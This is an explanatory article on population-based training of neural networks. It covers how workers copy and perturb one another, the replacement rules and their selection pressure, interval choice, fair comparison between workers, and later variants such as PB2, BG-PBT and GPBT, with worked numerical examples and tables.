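# Population-Based Training: Selection Among Networks During a Training Run

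## How population-based training works, and the ideas it rests on

Population-based training (PBT) trains a group of neural networks on the same task in parallel and compares their scores at intervals. It replaces each lagging network with a copy of a better one, slightly changes the training settings copied with it, and continues training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced the method at DeepMind in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* because how well a network trains depends heavily on settings that are hard to choose in advance. Researchers have since applied PBT to agents that play the video games Quake III and StarCraft II, and Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*.

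### Training a single network

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, written θ, and a large network has billions of them. Training means finding weights that give good outputs, as measured by the loss, a single number that grows as the outputs get worse. In each step of training, gradient descent computes, for all the weights at once, whether a small increase in each would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers it. Each step normally uses only a small random batch of training examples, which makes it less accurate but quicker to compute. Training takes many steps. In the 2017 experiments on machine translation, each network took 400,000.

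Hyperparameters (h) are the choices that gradient descent requires but does not adjust. The standard example is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. If it is too high, the weights overshoot and training may fail; if it is too low, training is very slow. Another is the dropout rate, the fraction of a network's internal signals that training switches off at random so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. The number of layers is also a hyperparameter.

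The training loss is a poor guide to choosing h, because a network can partly memorise its training examples. So researchers hold some examples back as a validation set, train one network per candidate setting, and keep the setting whose network scores best on that set. The winning score is partly due to luck with those examples, so an unbiased final figure needs a test set that plays no part in any decision. For one collection of logic puzzles, Xu and colleagues used 161,213 for gradient updates, 229 for comparing networks and 998 for reporting results.

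### Reinforcement learning

Much of the work on PBT concerns reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of being given correct answers. A useful example is the simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then dish it up and serve it. Each soup served earns the team 20 points.

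The network's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Given what the chef observes, the policy sets the probability of going left, picking something up, or waiting. The weights determine the policy. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over the episode, often with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Training consists of playing many episodes and adjusting the weights so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. Reinforcement learning works in much the same way for a language model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes it as sampling responses to a prompt, giving each a numerical reward for quality, and adjusting the weights to favour the high-reward ones.

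A chef that starts out moving at random will almost never serve a soup, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add a shaped reward, which gives small rewards for progress along the way, such as a point or two for each onion that goes into a pot. This speeds up learning, but an agent can get very good at collecting onion points while serving few soups. PBT can use the shaped reward for gradient updates and the score people care about, here the number of soups served, to select among networks.

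### The search for good hyperparameters

The oldest systematic approach is grid search, which trains a network for every combination of a few values chosen for each hyperparameter. Five values for each of three hyperparameters means 125 training runs, and with six hyperparameters it means 15,625. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed that drawing the combinations at random works better, because usually only a few hyperparameters matter for a given task and nobody knows beforehand which. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a three-by-three grid tries three distinct values of it in nine runs, while nine random draws try nine. They also compared random search over 32 hyperparameters with an expert's careful mix of manual and grid search. Random search did as well on four of seven data sets and better on one. They proposed it as the "natural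 baseline" for cleverer methods, and Jaderberg and colleagues used it as theirs. PBT without the copying is random search, so the comparison isolates the effect of copying.

Random search takes only as long as one training run, provided there are enough computers, but most of the networks train to the end under bad settings, and no run benefits from what another reveals. In sequential tuning, a researcher trains a network, looks at the result, adjusts the settings and trains again from scratch. Bayesian optimisation automates this by fitting a statistical model of which settings produce which scores and using it to pick the next trial. According to Jaderberg and colleagues, sequential methods generally find the best solutions, but each trial has to wait for the previous one to finish. In *Population based training of neural networks*, a post for DeepMind's website, Jaderberg (2017) put the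 time needed for hand tuning at weeks or even months. Xu and colleagues report that researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning still tune across consecutive runs.

The best learning rate at the start of training may be a bad one later on. This is especially likely in reinforcement learning, because the problem changes as the agent becomes able to reach new parts of its environment. A schedule, a sequence of values h₁, h₂, … over the run, would be better, but the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of training phases. Ten candidate learning rates and five phases already give 100,000. So the usual practice is to hold each hyperparameter fixed, or to let it decline along a simple curve chosen beforehand. With PBT, Jaderberg and colleagues tried to get a tuned schedule in the time of a single run by sharing results among the networks as they train.

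### The algorithm

PBT starts exactly as random search does, with a population of networks that have different random weights and different random hyperparameters. Each network, with its weights and hyperparameters, is a worker. The reinforcement learning experiments of 2017 used between 10 and 80 of them. Every worker then runs the same loop:

1. **Train.** The worker takes gradient steps on its own weights under its own hyperparameters.
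2. **Evaluate.** It measures its current performance, for example accuracy on the validation set or average return over recent episodes. Later papers call this score fitness.
3. **Check readiness.** If too few steps have passed since its hyperparameters last changed, it goes back to training, since the new values have not had time to show their effect. In the translation experiments the wait was 2,000 steps.
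4. **Exploit.** A worker that is ready compares its fitness with the others'. If it is weak by whatever rule the experimenter has set, it discards its weights and hyperparameters and copies those of a stronger worker. Otherwise it keeps what it has.
5. **Explore.** A worker that has just copied alters the copied hyperparameters, say by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2. The weights stay as they were in the stronger worker.
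6. **Continue.** Training resumes from there, with no restart.

When time runs out, PBT returns the weights of the worker with the highest fitness.

Population-based training doesn't need a central program to coordinate the workers. Each worker saves its weights, settings and scores to a shared folder and compares itself with the others by reading whatever is there at that moment, so fast workers don't have to wait for slow ones.

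The fitness function can be almost any measure that yields a number. Gradient descent needs a loss with a usable slope, so it cannot directly optimise "soups served" or the BLEU score, a standard measure of how closely a machine translation matches a human one. PBT's copying step depends only on which worker scored higher, so it can use such measures. Jaderberg and colleagues add that fitness and the training objective ought to be correlated. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026), a mathematical treatment of PBT, also describes each network as minimising its loss individually while the population raises fitness collectively.

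Here is one copying round with made-up numbers. Four workers, A to D, are learning to classify images, with learning rates of 0.1, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.001. After 2,000 steps their validation accuracies are 41%, 68%, 72% and 55%. A's learning rate is evidently too high. In this example, the worst worker copies the best, so A replaces its weights with C's and its accuracy becomes 72%. A also takes C's learning rate of 0.01 and multiplies it by 1.2, giving 0.012. B, C and D continue training with their own weights and learning rates. A and C now have identical weights, but they will diverge as they train on different random batches with slightly different learning rates.

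If A leads with 78% after another 2,000 steps and D is last, D copies A and multiplies the learning rate by 0.8, giving 0.0096. The weights D now holds have trained at 0.01, then at 0.012, and will train next at 0.0096, which is a learning-rate schedule that nobody set in advance. Three of the four workers now descend from the original C.

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a tiny problem. The true objective is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), which is highest when both weights are zero. The workers can only take gradient steps on a stand-in, 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), and occasionally measure the true score. Two workers start at θ = (0.9, 0.9), one with h = (1, 0) and the other with h = (0, 1). Trained separately with h fixed, each shrinks one weight to zero and never changes the other, so its true score cannot exceed 1.2 − 0.81, or about 0.4, however long it trains. If every four steps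 the weaker worker copies the better one's weights and slightly changes its own h, the pair reaches the optimum.

### Selection in the literal sense

Population-based training meets the conditions for evolution by natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin stated in 1970, so its talk of fitness and mutation is more than decoration. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets them out, these conditions don't mention genes or even living things. First, individuals in a population must differ, and workers differ in their weights and hyperparameters. Second, the differences must lead to different rates of survival and reproduction, and high-scoring workers are copied while low-scoring ones are removed. Third, parents and offspring must resemble each other in fitness, and a copy starts with exactly the weights that earned its parent's score.

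The philosopher Samir Okasha points out that Lewontin's conditions can all hold without the population changing. Fit parents might have many offspring that don't resemble them, while other parents of the same type have only a few that do. He instead requires that the parents with the most offspring have offspring that, on average, show more of the trait. PBT has little trouble meeting this requirement at the moment of copying, because the weights are copied exactly. Borghi and colleagues also connect PBT to evolution mathematically. When gradient training is much faster than copying and the population is very large, their equations for PBT reduce to a selection–mutation equation closely related to those of mathematical biology.

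Population-based training is better compared to breeding dogs or pigeons. The experimenter chooses the score that determines which networks are copied, and keeps the population at a fixed size because the number of computers is fixed.

### Inheriting what a worker has learned

PBT differs from most biology in that workers pass on the weights they acquired by training, as if a blacksmith's children were born with strong arms. This is usually called Lamarckian inheritance, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Koonin and Wolf (2009), in *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, give three criteria for it: the environment causes a heritable change, the change specifically affects the relevant genes, and the change is an adaptation to its cause. They judge the classic version untenable in biology because no mechanism writes an animal's improvements back into its genome. One exception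 is bacteria with the CRISPR system, which store fragments of an attacking virus's DNA in their own genome, use them to destroy that virus when it returns, and pass them to their descendants.

By these criteria, the weights in PBT are fully Lamarckian, because the data cause them to change and gradient descent directs the change toward reducing the error on those data. The hyperparameters follow ordinary Darwinism, since they change at random and selection then acts on the results. Each PBT worker therefore combines both kinds of inheritance.

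Turney doubted in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* that Lamarckian methods would get far in computing, because they require working backwards from the finished individual to the recipe that would produce it. He thought this was intractable for most interesting problems, but allowed that the difficulty disappears where recipe and individual are the same thing. This is true of PBT, where workers copy the same weights that perform the task.

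In *Lamarckian Evolution of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Prellberg and Kramer (2018) evolved the layout of image classifiers, training each new candidate for only four passes through the data. They compared candidates that kept their parent's weights wherever the shapes still fitted with candidates that started from random weights. With inheritance, accuracy on a standard set of small photographs reached 85% after a total of 128 passes, compared with 82% after 512 passes without it. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026), however, reports almost no difference between passing learned changes on to new individuals and discarding them. That learning took place within a single evaluation, so each new individual could presumably redo it easily. PBT is much closer to the image classifiers, because a worker that went back to random weights at every copying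 round would never finish training.

### A different method with the same name

In research on cooperation between AI agents and unfamiliar partners, "population-based training" often refers to a different method, which builds a varied pool of simulated partners and then trains one agent to work well with all of them. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) describe "the PBT approach" this way in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, as does *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025).

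Agents that train only with each other develop habits that other agents don't share. In a toy game that Ni and colleagues describe, one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it to a teammate by choosing one of four actions. Each pair that trains together settles on its own code, which a player from another pair misreads. Training with many partners is supposed to fix this.

Carroll and colleagues combined the two meanings. They drew pairs of Overcooked agents from a population and trained them together, hoping the variety would make the agents easier to play with, and they also replaced the worst agents with altered copies of the best, as in the 2017 algorithm. Work on partner pools can omit this replacement step, as *PopGen* (2026) does. Its partners are frozen programs, and only the one cooperating agent learns. That agent trains more often with the partners it does badly with, but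 there is no selection among networks.

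## Which workers are replaced, by whom, and when

In the four-worker example above, the worst worker copied the best. Most implementations don't copy only the best worker, because doing so soon leaves the population with little variety. They must also specify how long workers train between comparisons and, since workers rarely progress at the same speed, which saved version of each network to compare.

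### Replacement rules

*Truncation selection* ranks all workers by fitness. Each worker in the bottom 20% copies a worker picked at random from the top 20%. With 40 workers, each of the 8 worst copies one of the 8 best, all equally likely to be picked, and the 24 in the middle continue training. The 20% cut-off comes from Jaderberg and colleagues. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) uses 25%, and *Sample Factory* (2020), which trained agents to play a research version of Doom, uses 30%.

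In a *binary tournament*, each worker picks another at random from the whole population and copies it if the other's score is higher. This method does not rank the population, and even the second-best worker loses its weights if it draws the best.

The table shows how strongly each rule favours the leaders. It gives the average number of workers that hold a network's weights after one copying round, for a large population with accurate scores in which all workers act at once.

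| Network's position before the round | Truncation at 20% | Binary tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 2 |
| Better than 75% of the others | 1 | 1.5 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 |
| Better than 25% of the others | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 |
| Share of workers overwritten | 20% | 50% |

With N workers, the worker ranked r keeps its weights if it draws one of the N − r workers ranked below it, which has probability (N − r)/(N − 1). Each of those N − r workers draws it, and so copies its weights, with probability 1/(N − 1). The expected number of workers with its weights after the tournament is therefore 2(N − r)/(N − 1), which gives the tournament column.

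Both truncation and the tournament double the number of copies of the best network in one round. They also improve the population's average by nearly the same amount. If positions run from 0 for the worst worker to 1 for the best, one round raises the average from 0.5 to 0.66 under truncation and to 0.67 under the tournament. But the tournament overwrites two and a half times as many workers. About 63% of the distinct networks survive a tournament round, compared with 80% under truncation, so one lineage should take over sooner under the tournament.

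Jaderberg and colleagues compared truncation with the tournament rule on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real photographs. Fitness was a version of the Inception score, which uses an image classifier to rate generated images. With 45 workers, truncation reached 6.80 and the tournament 6.77, while 45 networks trained without copying, on the best hand-designed schedule, reached 6.38. On the standard Inception score, which was not used for selection, the figures were 6.89, 6.74 and 6.45. Truncation did better than the tournament, but both beat training without copying by a larger margin. Preliminary runs on Atari games gave similar results. Jaderberg and colleagues recommended truncation but said the question needed more work.

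Both rules act on any difference in score, however small. The third rule from 2017 requires evidence. A worker picks another at random and compares the two sets of returns from their last ten episodes with Welch's t-test, a standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. The test divides the difference between the averages by its likely error:

t = (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁²/10 + s₂²/10)

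Here m₁ and m₂ are the average returns and s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations. Suppose a worker averages 50 points and its opponent 60, both with a standard deviation of 20. Then t is about 1.1, below the roughly 2.1 needed for significance at the usual 5% level, and the worker keeps its weights. If the opponent averages 80, t is about 3.4 and the worker copies it. Adding the t-test to a binary tournament can only prevent copying, so selection favours the leaders less. With ten episodes, the test also misses many real differences. Jaderberg and colleagues used it for machine translation.

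A simpler safeguard is to require a minimum performance gap before copying. For one-on-one Doom matches, *Sample Factory* blocked copying between agents whose win rates differed by less than 0.35, in order to preserve variety. Xu and colleagues train language models whose scores are noisy because the validation sets are small. They consider only the bottom quarter of workers and measure how far each one trails the best. A worker copies new weights if the gap exceeds the standard deviation of the scores or 5% of the best score, whichever is larger. If the gap is smaller than that but exceeds a tenth of the standard deviation or 2% of the best score, whichever is larger, the worker keeps its weights and tries new hyperparameters. For example, if the best worker scores 70% and the standard deviation is 2 points, the thresholds are 3.5 and 1.4 points. A bottom-quarter worker at 68% then keeps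 its weights and tries new hyperparameters, while one at 65% copies new weights. Those weights can come from any of the top 30% of workers, or from one of up to ten older saved networks that did at least as well as the current best.

*A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) divides training into short stretches called trials. When a trial ends, it initiates one binary tournament against a randomly drawn opponent, and the next trial starts from the winner's weights and hyperparameters. Every trial is therefore compared with another at least once, which Li and colleagues think is important in populations of only 20 or so. A network's generation is the number of trials it has behind it, and the opponent must come from the same generation or a slightly earlier one. Opponents from earlier generations have had less training, so the initiator should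 win more often than in a plain tournament, which presumably makes the selection pressure weaker. If the initiator loses to one of them, training resumes from that less-trained network.

In the mathematical treatment by Borghi and colleagues, each worker has a fixed chance per round of copying another, whatever its own score, so even the best worker can lose its weights. A copying worker chooses which one to copy with probability proportional to exp(fitness). Unlike the other rules, this one depends on the units of fitness. In the earlier example, four workers had accuracies of 41%, 68%, 72% and 55%. If accuracy is written as a fraction, the best worker has a 28% chance of being chosen for each copy and the worst has a 21% chance. If it is written as a percentage, the best worker's chance is 98%.

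### The waiting interval

In the 2017 reinforcement learning experiments, workers trained for 1 million to 10 million environment steps between comparisons. The Atari agents trained for 250 million steps in total, which allowed time for 25 to 250 rounds of copying. The translation networks trained for 2,000 steps between comparisons, and the image generators for 5,000 steps out of a million, which allowed time for 200 rounds in each case.

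If the interval is too short, a worker's score mostly reflects the weights it inherited, and selection favors whatever raises the score immediately. Doulazmi and colleagues describe two ways this makes a population collapse. First, a lower learning rate often raises the score immediately because the network settles into the solution it already has, so selection keeps lowering the rate until no worker can find a better solution. Second, frequent copying fills the population with near-identical networks, which can happen even if every worker has the same fixed hyperparameters.

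In tests on simulated bodies learning to move, PBT used 32 workers and a copying round every million steps. On a two-legged walker, it led random search by 3,822 points to 3,309 after 50 million steps. After a billion steps, some 950 copying rounds later, PBT had reached only 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005.

If the interval between copies is too long, bad workers waste compute for longer and the hyperparameters can change only a few times in the run. With no copying, PBT is random search. Doulazmi and colleagues ran PBT with intervals of 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. An interval of 50 million worked best for a simulated humanoid and 25 million for a simulated cheetah, and most of the longer intervals beat random search. The best interval is therefore finite but depends on the task.

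Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, also found that the best interval between replacements depends on the task. Using populations of 8, they ran the original PBT and four descendants with intervals of 1%, 3.3%, 10% and 33.3% of the training budget. The humanoid did best with the two longest intervals and a one-legged hopper with the two shortest. They knew of no way to choose the interval in advance, so their method starts at 1% and, whenever progress stalls, restarts from partly scrambled weights with the interval doubled. On average over eight tasks, it beat all five older methods with untuned intervals. One of the five slightly outperformed it once tuned, but the difference was not statistically significant and the tuning took four times the compute. Of the changes they made to their own method, holding the interval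 constant across restarts hurt performance most, so much of the method's advantage seems to come from lengthening the interval.

The interval can also vary within a run. In *DexPBT*, Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robot hands with a round every 20 million steps, but allowed no copying in the first 200 million. Without that delay, copies of one lucky starting network might fill the population. A worker whose hyperparameters had changed also skipped comparisons for the next 50 million steps, because some changes lower performance at first and improve it only later.

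### Asynchronous and interrupted training

Because workers share results through a folder, one can copy another whether that worker is still training, finished or switched off. It needs only the other's latest checkpoint, the file of weights and settings saved in the folder.

Cloud providers rent out some machines cheaply on condition that they can take them back at any moment. For these machines, Jaderberg and colleagues suggest letting each worker train for a fixed number of steps at its own pace, then holding a copying round once most workers have finished. A few machines could also train the whole population by taking its members in turn. This takes longer but keeps PBT's advantage over random search for the same total compute.

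If a machine fails in the system of Petrenko and colleagues, the other workers keep comparing themselves with its last checkpoint. Training survived the loss of one or a few workers, especially in larger populations. However, a dead worker sinks to the bottom of the ranking and takes up a place there, which can keep a poorly performing live worker from copying a better one. Xu and colleagues drop a stalled worker from the comparison once it falls more than two hours behind. In their system, a worker that crashes copies another or changes its hyperparameters when it restarts.

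Li and colleagues instead put all decisions in a central service. They objected that earlier systems required every worker to run continuously and simultaneously, and required the training code to use information about the rest of the population to copy weights and change hyperparameters. In their system, a worker requests a trial from the service, which returns hyperparameters and the location of a checkpoint. The worker loads the checkpoint, trains for a short stretch such as 1,000 steps, reports its score and the location of its new checkpoint, and requests another trial. Li and colleagues call this a black-box design because the service needs no information about the network, the loss or the training code.

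The service stores every trial in a database and handles each request independently, so it can resume after a fault by marking unfinished trials as stopped and issuing new ones. A machine failure should therefore lose about one trial's work. Shorter trials reduce that loss but have more overhead per training step, because starting a trial is the largest part of the overhead.

The same design lets a few machines simulate a large population. The service always continues the oldest trial that has not yet initiated a tournament, and it waits until a generation is complete before holding that generation's tournaments. Li and colleagues used five workers to train populations of 5 and 20 on WaveNet, a network that generates speech. For the same total compute, the population of 5 did better, since each of its networks got about four times as many training steps. For the same number of steps per network,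 the population of 20 did better. When PBT compares individual workers, the result can likewise depend on whether one counts steps or compute.

### Comparing workers fairly

The simplest approach, used in the original PBT, is to compare every worker's latest checkpoint. Suppose worker A starts at once, while worker B's job waits four hours in a queue. Ten hours after A starts, A scores 66%, and B, which has trained for six hours, scores 64%. A scored only 60% after six hours of training, so B is learning faster. But if the rule makes the two compete, B discards its weights and its better hyperparameters and copies A, because A has scored higher by using more compute.

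Copying A can make sense for B when the deadline is an hour away, because B gains two points immediately. If much training remains, though, the population loses B's hyperparameters, which would have taken it further.

Petrenko and colleagues instead compare a worker that started late with checkpoints the other workers saved at the same number of steps. In the example, B at 64% would be compared with A at 60% and keep its weights. This works well where steps take about the same amount of compute for every worker. Xu and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning for language models, hyperparameters can change the compute per step by orders of magnitude.

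Which worker is replaced can depend on whether workers are compared at equal steps or equal compute. Suppose worker C samples 16 answers to each puzzle at every step, worker D samples 4, and the time per step is proportional to the number of answers. After 100 steps, C scores 70% and D scores 64%, so D copies C if they are compared at equal steps. But those 100 steps took C 40 hours and D 10. After 40 hours, D has taken 400 steps and scores, say, 74%, so C copies D if they are compared at equal compute.

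Xu and colleagues therefore match workers by accumulated running time, excluding time when a job is suspended. This comparison is fair only if the machines are equally fast, since a worker on a slower one would look worse whatever its hyperparameters.

Li and colleagues' restriction on opponents is a rough form of matching by steps, because it keeps a slow worker from being compared with networks that have been through more trials. They tested it against drawing opponents only from the same generation and against drawing them from any generation. Their rule gave the lowest loss at equal total compute, and they suggest that it reduces the effect of speed differences between workers. They tested it on one task, with the learning rate as the only hyperparameter.

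### What a worker copies and what it keeps

A worker that copies another takes both its weights and its hyperparameters. If each worker trains several networks together, it copies all of them. In the 2017 work on generative adversarial networks, for example, workers copied both the generator and the discriminator. Doulazmi and colleagues make an exception. When a worker that seldom undergoes selection copies one that often does, it takes only the weights, because frequent selection may have favored hyperparameters that produce quick gains.

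Xu and colleagues also copy the optimiser state. Common forms of gradient descent use running averages of recent gradients, the slopes that determine which way each weight moves, to set the size and direction of the next step. A worker that kept its old averages would at first update its new weights using gradients from the network it had just discarded.

A replaced worker keeps its machine and its own random stream of training examples. In the system of Xu and colleagues, it also keeps its clocks and its count of training iterations. It can copy only networks saved at or before its own clock time, so it never receives a network with more running time than its own clock shows.

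Other software copies the counter along with the weights. The documentation for Ray, a widely used toolkit for distributed computing, tells users in *Visualizing Population Based Training (PBT) Hyperparameter Optimization* to save the step count in the checkpoint and load it on every restart. Otherwise a worker repeats an iteration after loading, and its checkpoint schedule drifts out of step with its schedule for changing hyperparameters.

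## How new hyperparameters are chosen, and what copying and adapting each contribute

In the explore step, the 2017 PBT algorithm changes hyperparameters at random. Later versions choose them using the population's earlier results, which helps most when there are few workers.

### Random changes

Jaderberg and colleagues used two rules for choosing new hyperparameters. Under the *perturb* rule, a worker multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random for each one. Under the *resample* rule, the worker replaces each copied value, with some fixed probability, by a new draw from the range sampled at the start of the run. Perturbing keeps a worker close to settings that have just done well, while resampling can take it anywhere in the range.

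Perturbing by factors of 0.8 and 1.2 changes a hyperparameter slowly. Raising the learning rate tenfold takes 13 increases and lowering it tenfold takes 11 decreases, and a lineage gets at most one change per copying round. For the image generators, Jaderberg and colleagues used factors of 2.0 and 0.5, which cover a tenfold change in four steps. The factors 0.8 and 1.2 also tend to lower the value, since one increase and one decrease together leave 96% of it. After 100 perturbations without selection, a typical learning rate would be about 13% of its starting value. Doulazmi and colleagues use 0.8 and 1.25, which cancel exactly.

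Xu and colleagues add a step before the random change. A worker that copies a stronger worker's weights first sets each hyperparameter to either its own old value or the stronger worker's, with equal probability, and then alters some of them. Some hyperparameters aren't numbers, such as the choice of reinforcement learning objective, and the worker alters these by switching to another option at random.

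### Predicting which settings will work

Random changes make no use of failures. If three workers have ruined their training with a learning rate of 0.01, nothing stops a fourth from trying it. Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts (2020), in *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits*, replaced the random step with a form of Bayesian optimisation and left the rest of PBT alone. After every interval, their method, PB2, records which hyperparameters each worker used and how much its score changed. It fits a Gaussian process to these records. This is a statistical model that gives, for any settings x, a predicted gain μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near settings that workers have already tried and large elsewhere. A replaced worker then trains with the settings that have the highest value of

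μ(x) + √β · σ(x)

where β determines how much an untested setting counts in its own favour. Problems of this kind are called bandit problems, after a gambler who has to choose between a slot machine that has paid well so far and one that nobody has tried.

In a made-up example with β = 1, the model predicts a gain of 30 points with an uncertainty of 5 for a learning rate of 0.001, and a gain of 20 points with an uncertainty of 20 for 0.0001. The totals are 35 and 40, so the worker gets 0.0001. If a second worker needs settings in the same round, PB2 doesn't have to wait for the first result. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process depends only on which settings workers have tried, not on how they scored, so PB2 can lower its uncertainty for 0.0001 at once. If that drops to 8, the total for 0.0001 is 28 and the second worker gets 0.001.

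The best settings change during training, so PB2 gives old records less weight. It treats the function that links settings to gains as a blend of the previous round's function and a random new one:

fₜ₊₁ = √(1−ω) · fₜ + √ω · gₜ₊₁

PB2 estimates ω, a number between 0 and 1, from the data. The correlation between the functions k rounds apart is (1−ω)^(k/2). If ω is 0.1, the correlation is 0.59 after ten rounds and 0.12 after forty.

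Unlike PBT, PB2 has a mathematical guarantee on its regret, the difference between the gain that the best possible settings would have given in a round and the gain the population got. If the function relating hyperparameters to gain barely changes between rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as training goes on, and the bound is tighter for larger populations. If each round's function is unrelated to the last, this is not guaranteed. The proof also assumes that each round's gain depends only on that round's hyperparameters. In real training, the gain also depends on how earlier hyperparameters changed the weights, so the proof ignores benefits that appear only in later rounds.

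Parker-Holder and colleagues compared PB2 with a PBT that was identical apart from the explore step. Each worker trained for a million steps, with a copying round every 50,000. These are the median best scores over ten repeats with four workers:

| Task | Random search | PBT | PB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | 234 | 223 | 276 |
| LunarLander | 161 | 159 | 235 |
| Hopper | 1,638 | 1,492 | 2,346 |
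| Inverted double pendulum | 8,094 | 8,893 | 8,179 |

Ordinary PBT did worse than random search on three of the four tasks. With eight workers, it scored 277 on BipedalWalker against random search's 240, and PB2's lead over PBT on that task shrank from 24% to 5%. With 16 workers, both PBT and PB2 solved the task.

Another test shows why small populations do poorly. The experimenters let the batch size, the amount of experience used for each gradient step, start anywhere between 5,000 and 200,000. At 200,000, a single step takes up a fifth of a worker's training. Perturbation alone needs 17 decreases in a row to get from there to 5,000, and the run has only about 20 rounds. PB2, which can jump straight to any value, reached 203 on BipedalWalker, while PBT reached −12.

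In Doulazmi and colleagues' billion-step runs with 32 workers, though, PB2 fell behind random search just as PBT did. PB2 was designed for much smaller populations, but the PB2 paper's explanation for PBT's failures, that blind search needs many workers, must still be incomplete.

### Settings that are not numbers

PB2 handles only continuous quantities such as the learning rate. It chooses among categories at random, and its model ignores which category a worker was using. This is a problem when the best value of a continuous setting depends on the category. *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* (Parker-Holder, Desai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a toy task in which the category is "sine" or "cosine" and the score is the sine or cosine of a number between 0 and π/2. The best number is π/2 for sine and 0 for cosine, so averaging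 over the two categories is useless.

PB2-Mult and PB2-Mix both first pick a category with a bandit algorithm that favours categories with good recent gains, but they then choose numerical values differently. PB2-Mult fits a separate Gaussian process for each category, while PB2-Mix fits a single one and learns from the data how far results under one category should inform predictions under another.

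PB2-Mult and PB2-Mix were both tested on seven Procgen games, whose levels are generated by a program so that agents can't memorise them. Four workers tuned four numerical hyperparameters and the type of data augmentation, which distorts the game's images during training so that the agent learns not to depend on incidental details. With PB2's average score set at 100%, PBT scored 86%, PB2-Mult 105% and PB2-Mix 112%. The gain from PB2 to PB2-Mix was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). PB2-Mult had done best on the toy task, but here it probably had too little data for each of its separate models, because there were eight types of augmentation and only four workers.

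Fitting the model takes a few seconds per round, which hardly matters if a training run lasts hours. Parker-Holder and colleagues say the original PBT may even be better when simulation takes very little compute and many computers are available, because random changes can then cover the hyperparameter space anyway.

### Changing the architecture as well

Copying weights requires the two networks to have the same shape, so ordinary PBT can't tune the number or width of layers. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2022) removes this limit by dividing a run into generations. Within a generation, workers copy both weights and architecture, and a model similar to PB2's proposes new hyperparameters. When scores stop rising, a new generation starts with fresh networks of different shapes. Each learns partly by imitating the best network of the previous generation,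 a technique called distillation, and partly from the game's reward. The share of imitation falls to zero by the end of the generation.

This method, BG-PBT, searches over 15 settings at once: nine hyperparameters and six that describe the networks. Gaussian processes work badly in so many dimensions because a few dozen records leave most of the space empty. BG-PBT therefore proposes settings only within a limited region around the current best. The region grows when its proposals put workers among the leaders and shrinks when they don't. If it becomes too small, the search restarts.

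With eight workers and 150 million steps each, BG-PBT beat PBT and PB2 on all seven simulated robot tasks. On the cheetah task, it scored 13,450, against 8,455 for PBT and 8,629 for PB2. It also beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation on five of the seven, though that method had 50 full training runs, about six times the compute. BG-PBT uses some extra simulation for distillation, but it stayed ahead of the other automated methods when Wan and colleagues roughly halved its budget.

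Wan and colleagues also ran BG-PBT with the improved proposals but without generations. This scored 9,483 on the cheetah, so most of the gain there came from the generations. But leaving them out improved the humanoid's score from 9,171 to 10,359. The test removes new architectures and fresh weights together, so it doesn't show which of the two helped the cheetah. Fresh weights are a good candidate, because small populations may copy mediocre behaviour early and get stuck with it. Wan and colleagues give this as the reason random search matched or beat PBT and PB2 on four of the seven tasks.

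### Moving towards the winner

Bai and Cheng (2024), in *Generalized Population-Based Training for Hyperparameter Optimization in Reinforcement Learning*, use past results without fitting a statistical model. When a weak worker loses to a stronger one, it copies the winner's weights but keeps its own hyperparameters and moves them towards the winner's:

v′ = r₁v + r₂(x_winner − x_loser)
x′ = x_loser + v′

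The velocity v starts at zero and carries over part of the previous change. r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. If the loser's learning rate is 0.0010, the winner's is 0.0004 and r₂ is 0.5, the velocity is −0.0003 and the loser's new rate is 0.0007. If the worker loses again, part of that −0.0003 goes into the next change.

Bai and Cheng wanted to protect "late bloomers", workers whose settings would work well if they had longer to train. Ordinary PBT discards a loser's settings entirely, whereas their method lets those settings keep some influence. The method relies on the difference between the two workers' settings pointing toward better settings, which it may not do when the winner is ahead because of better weights.

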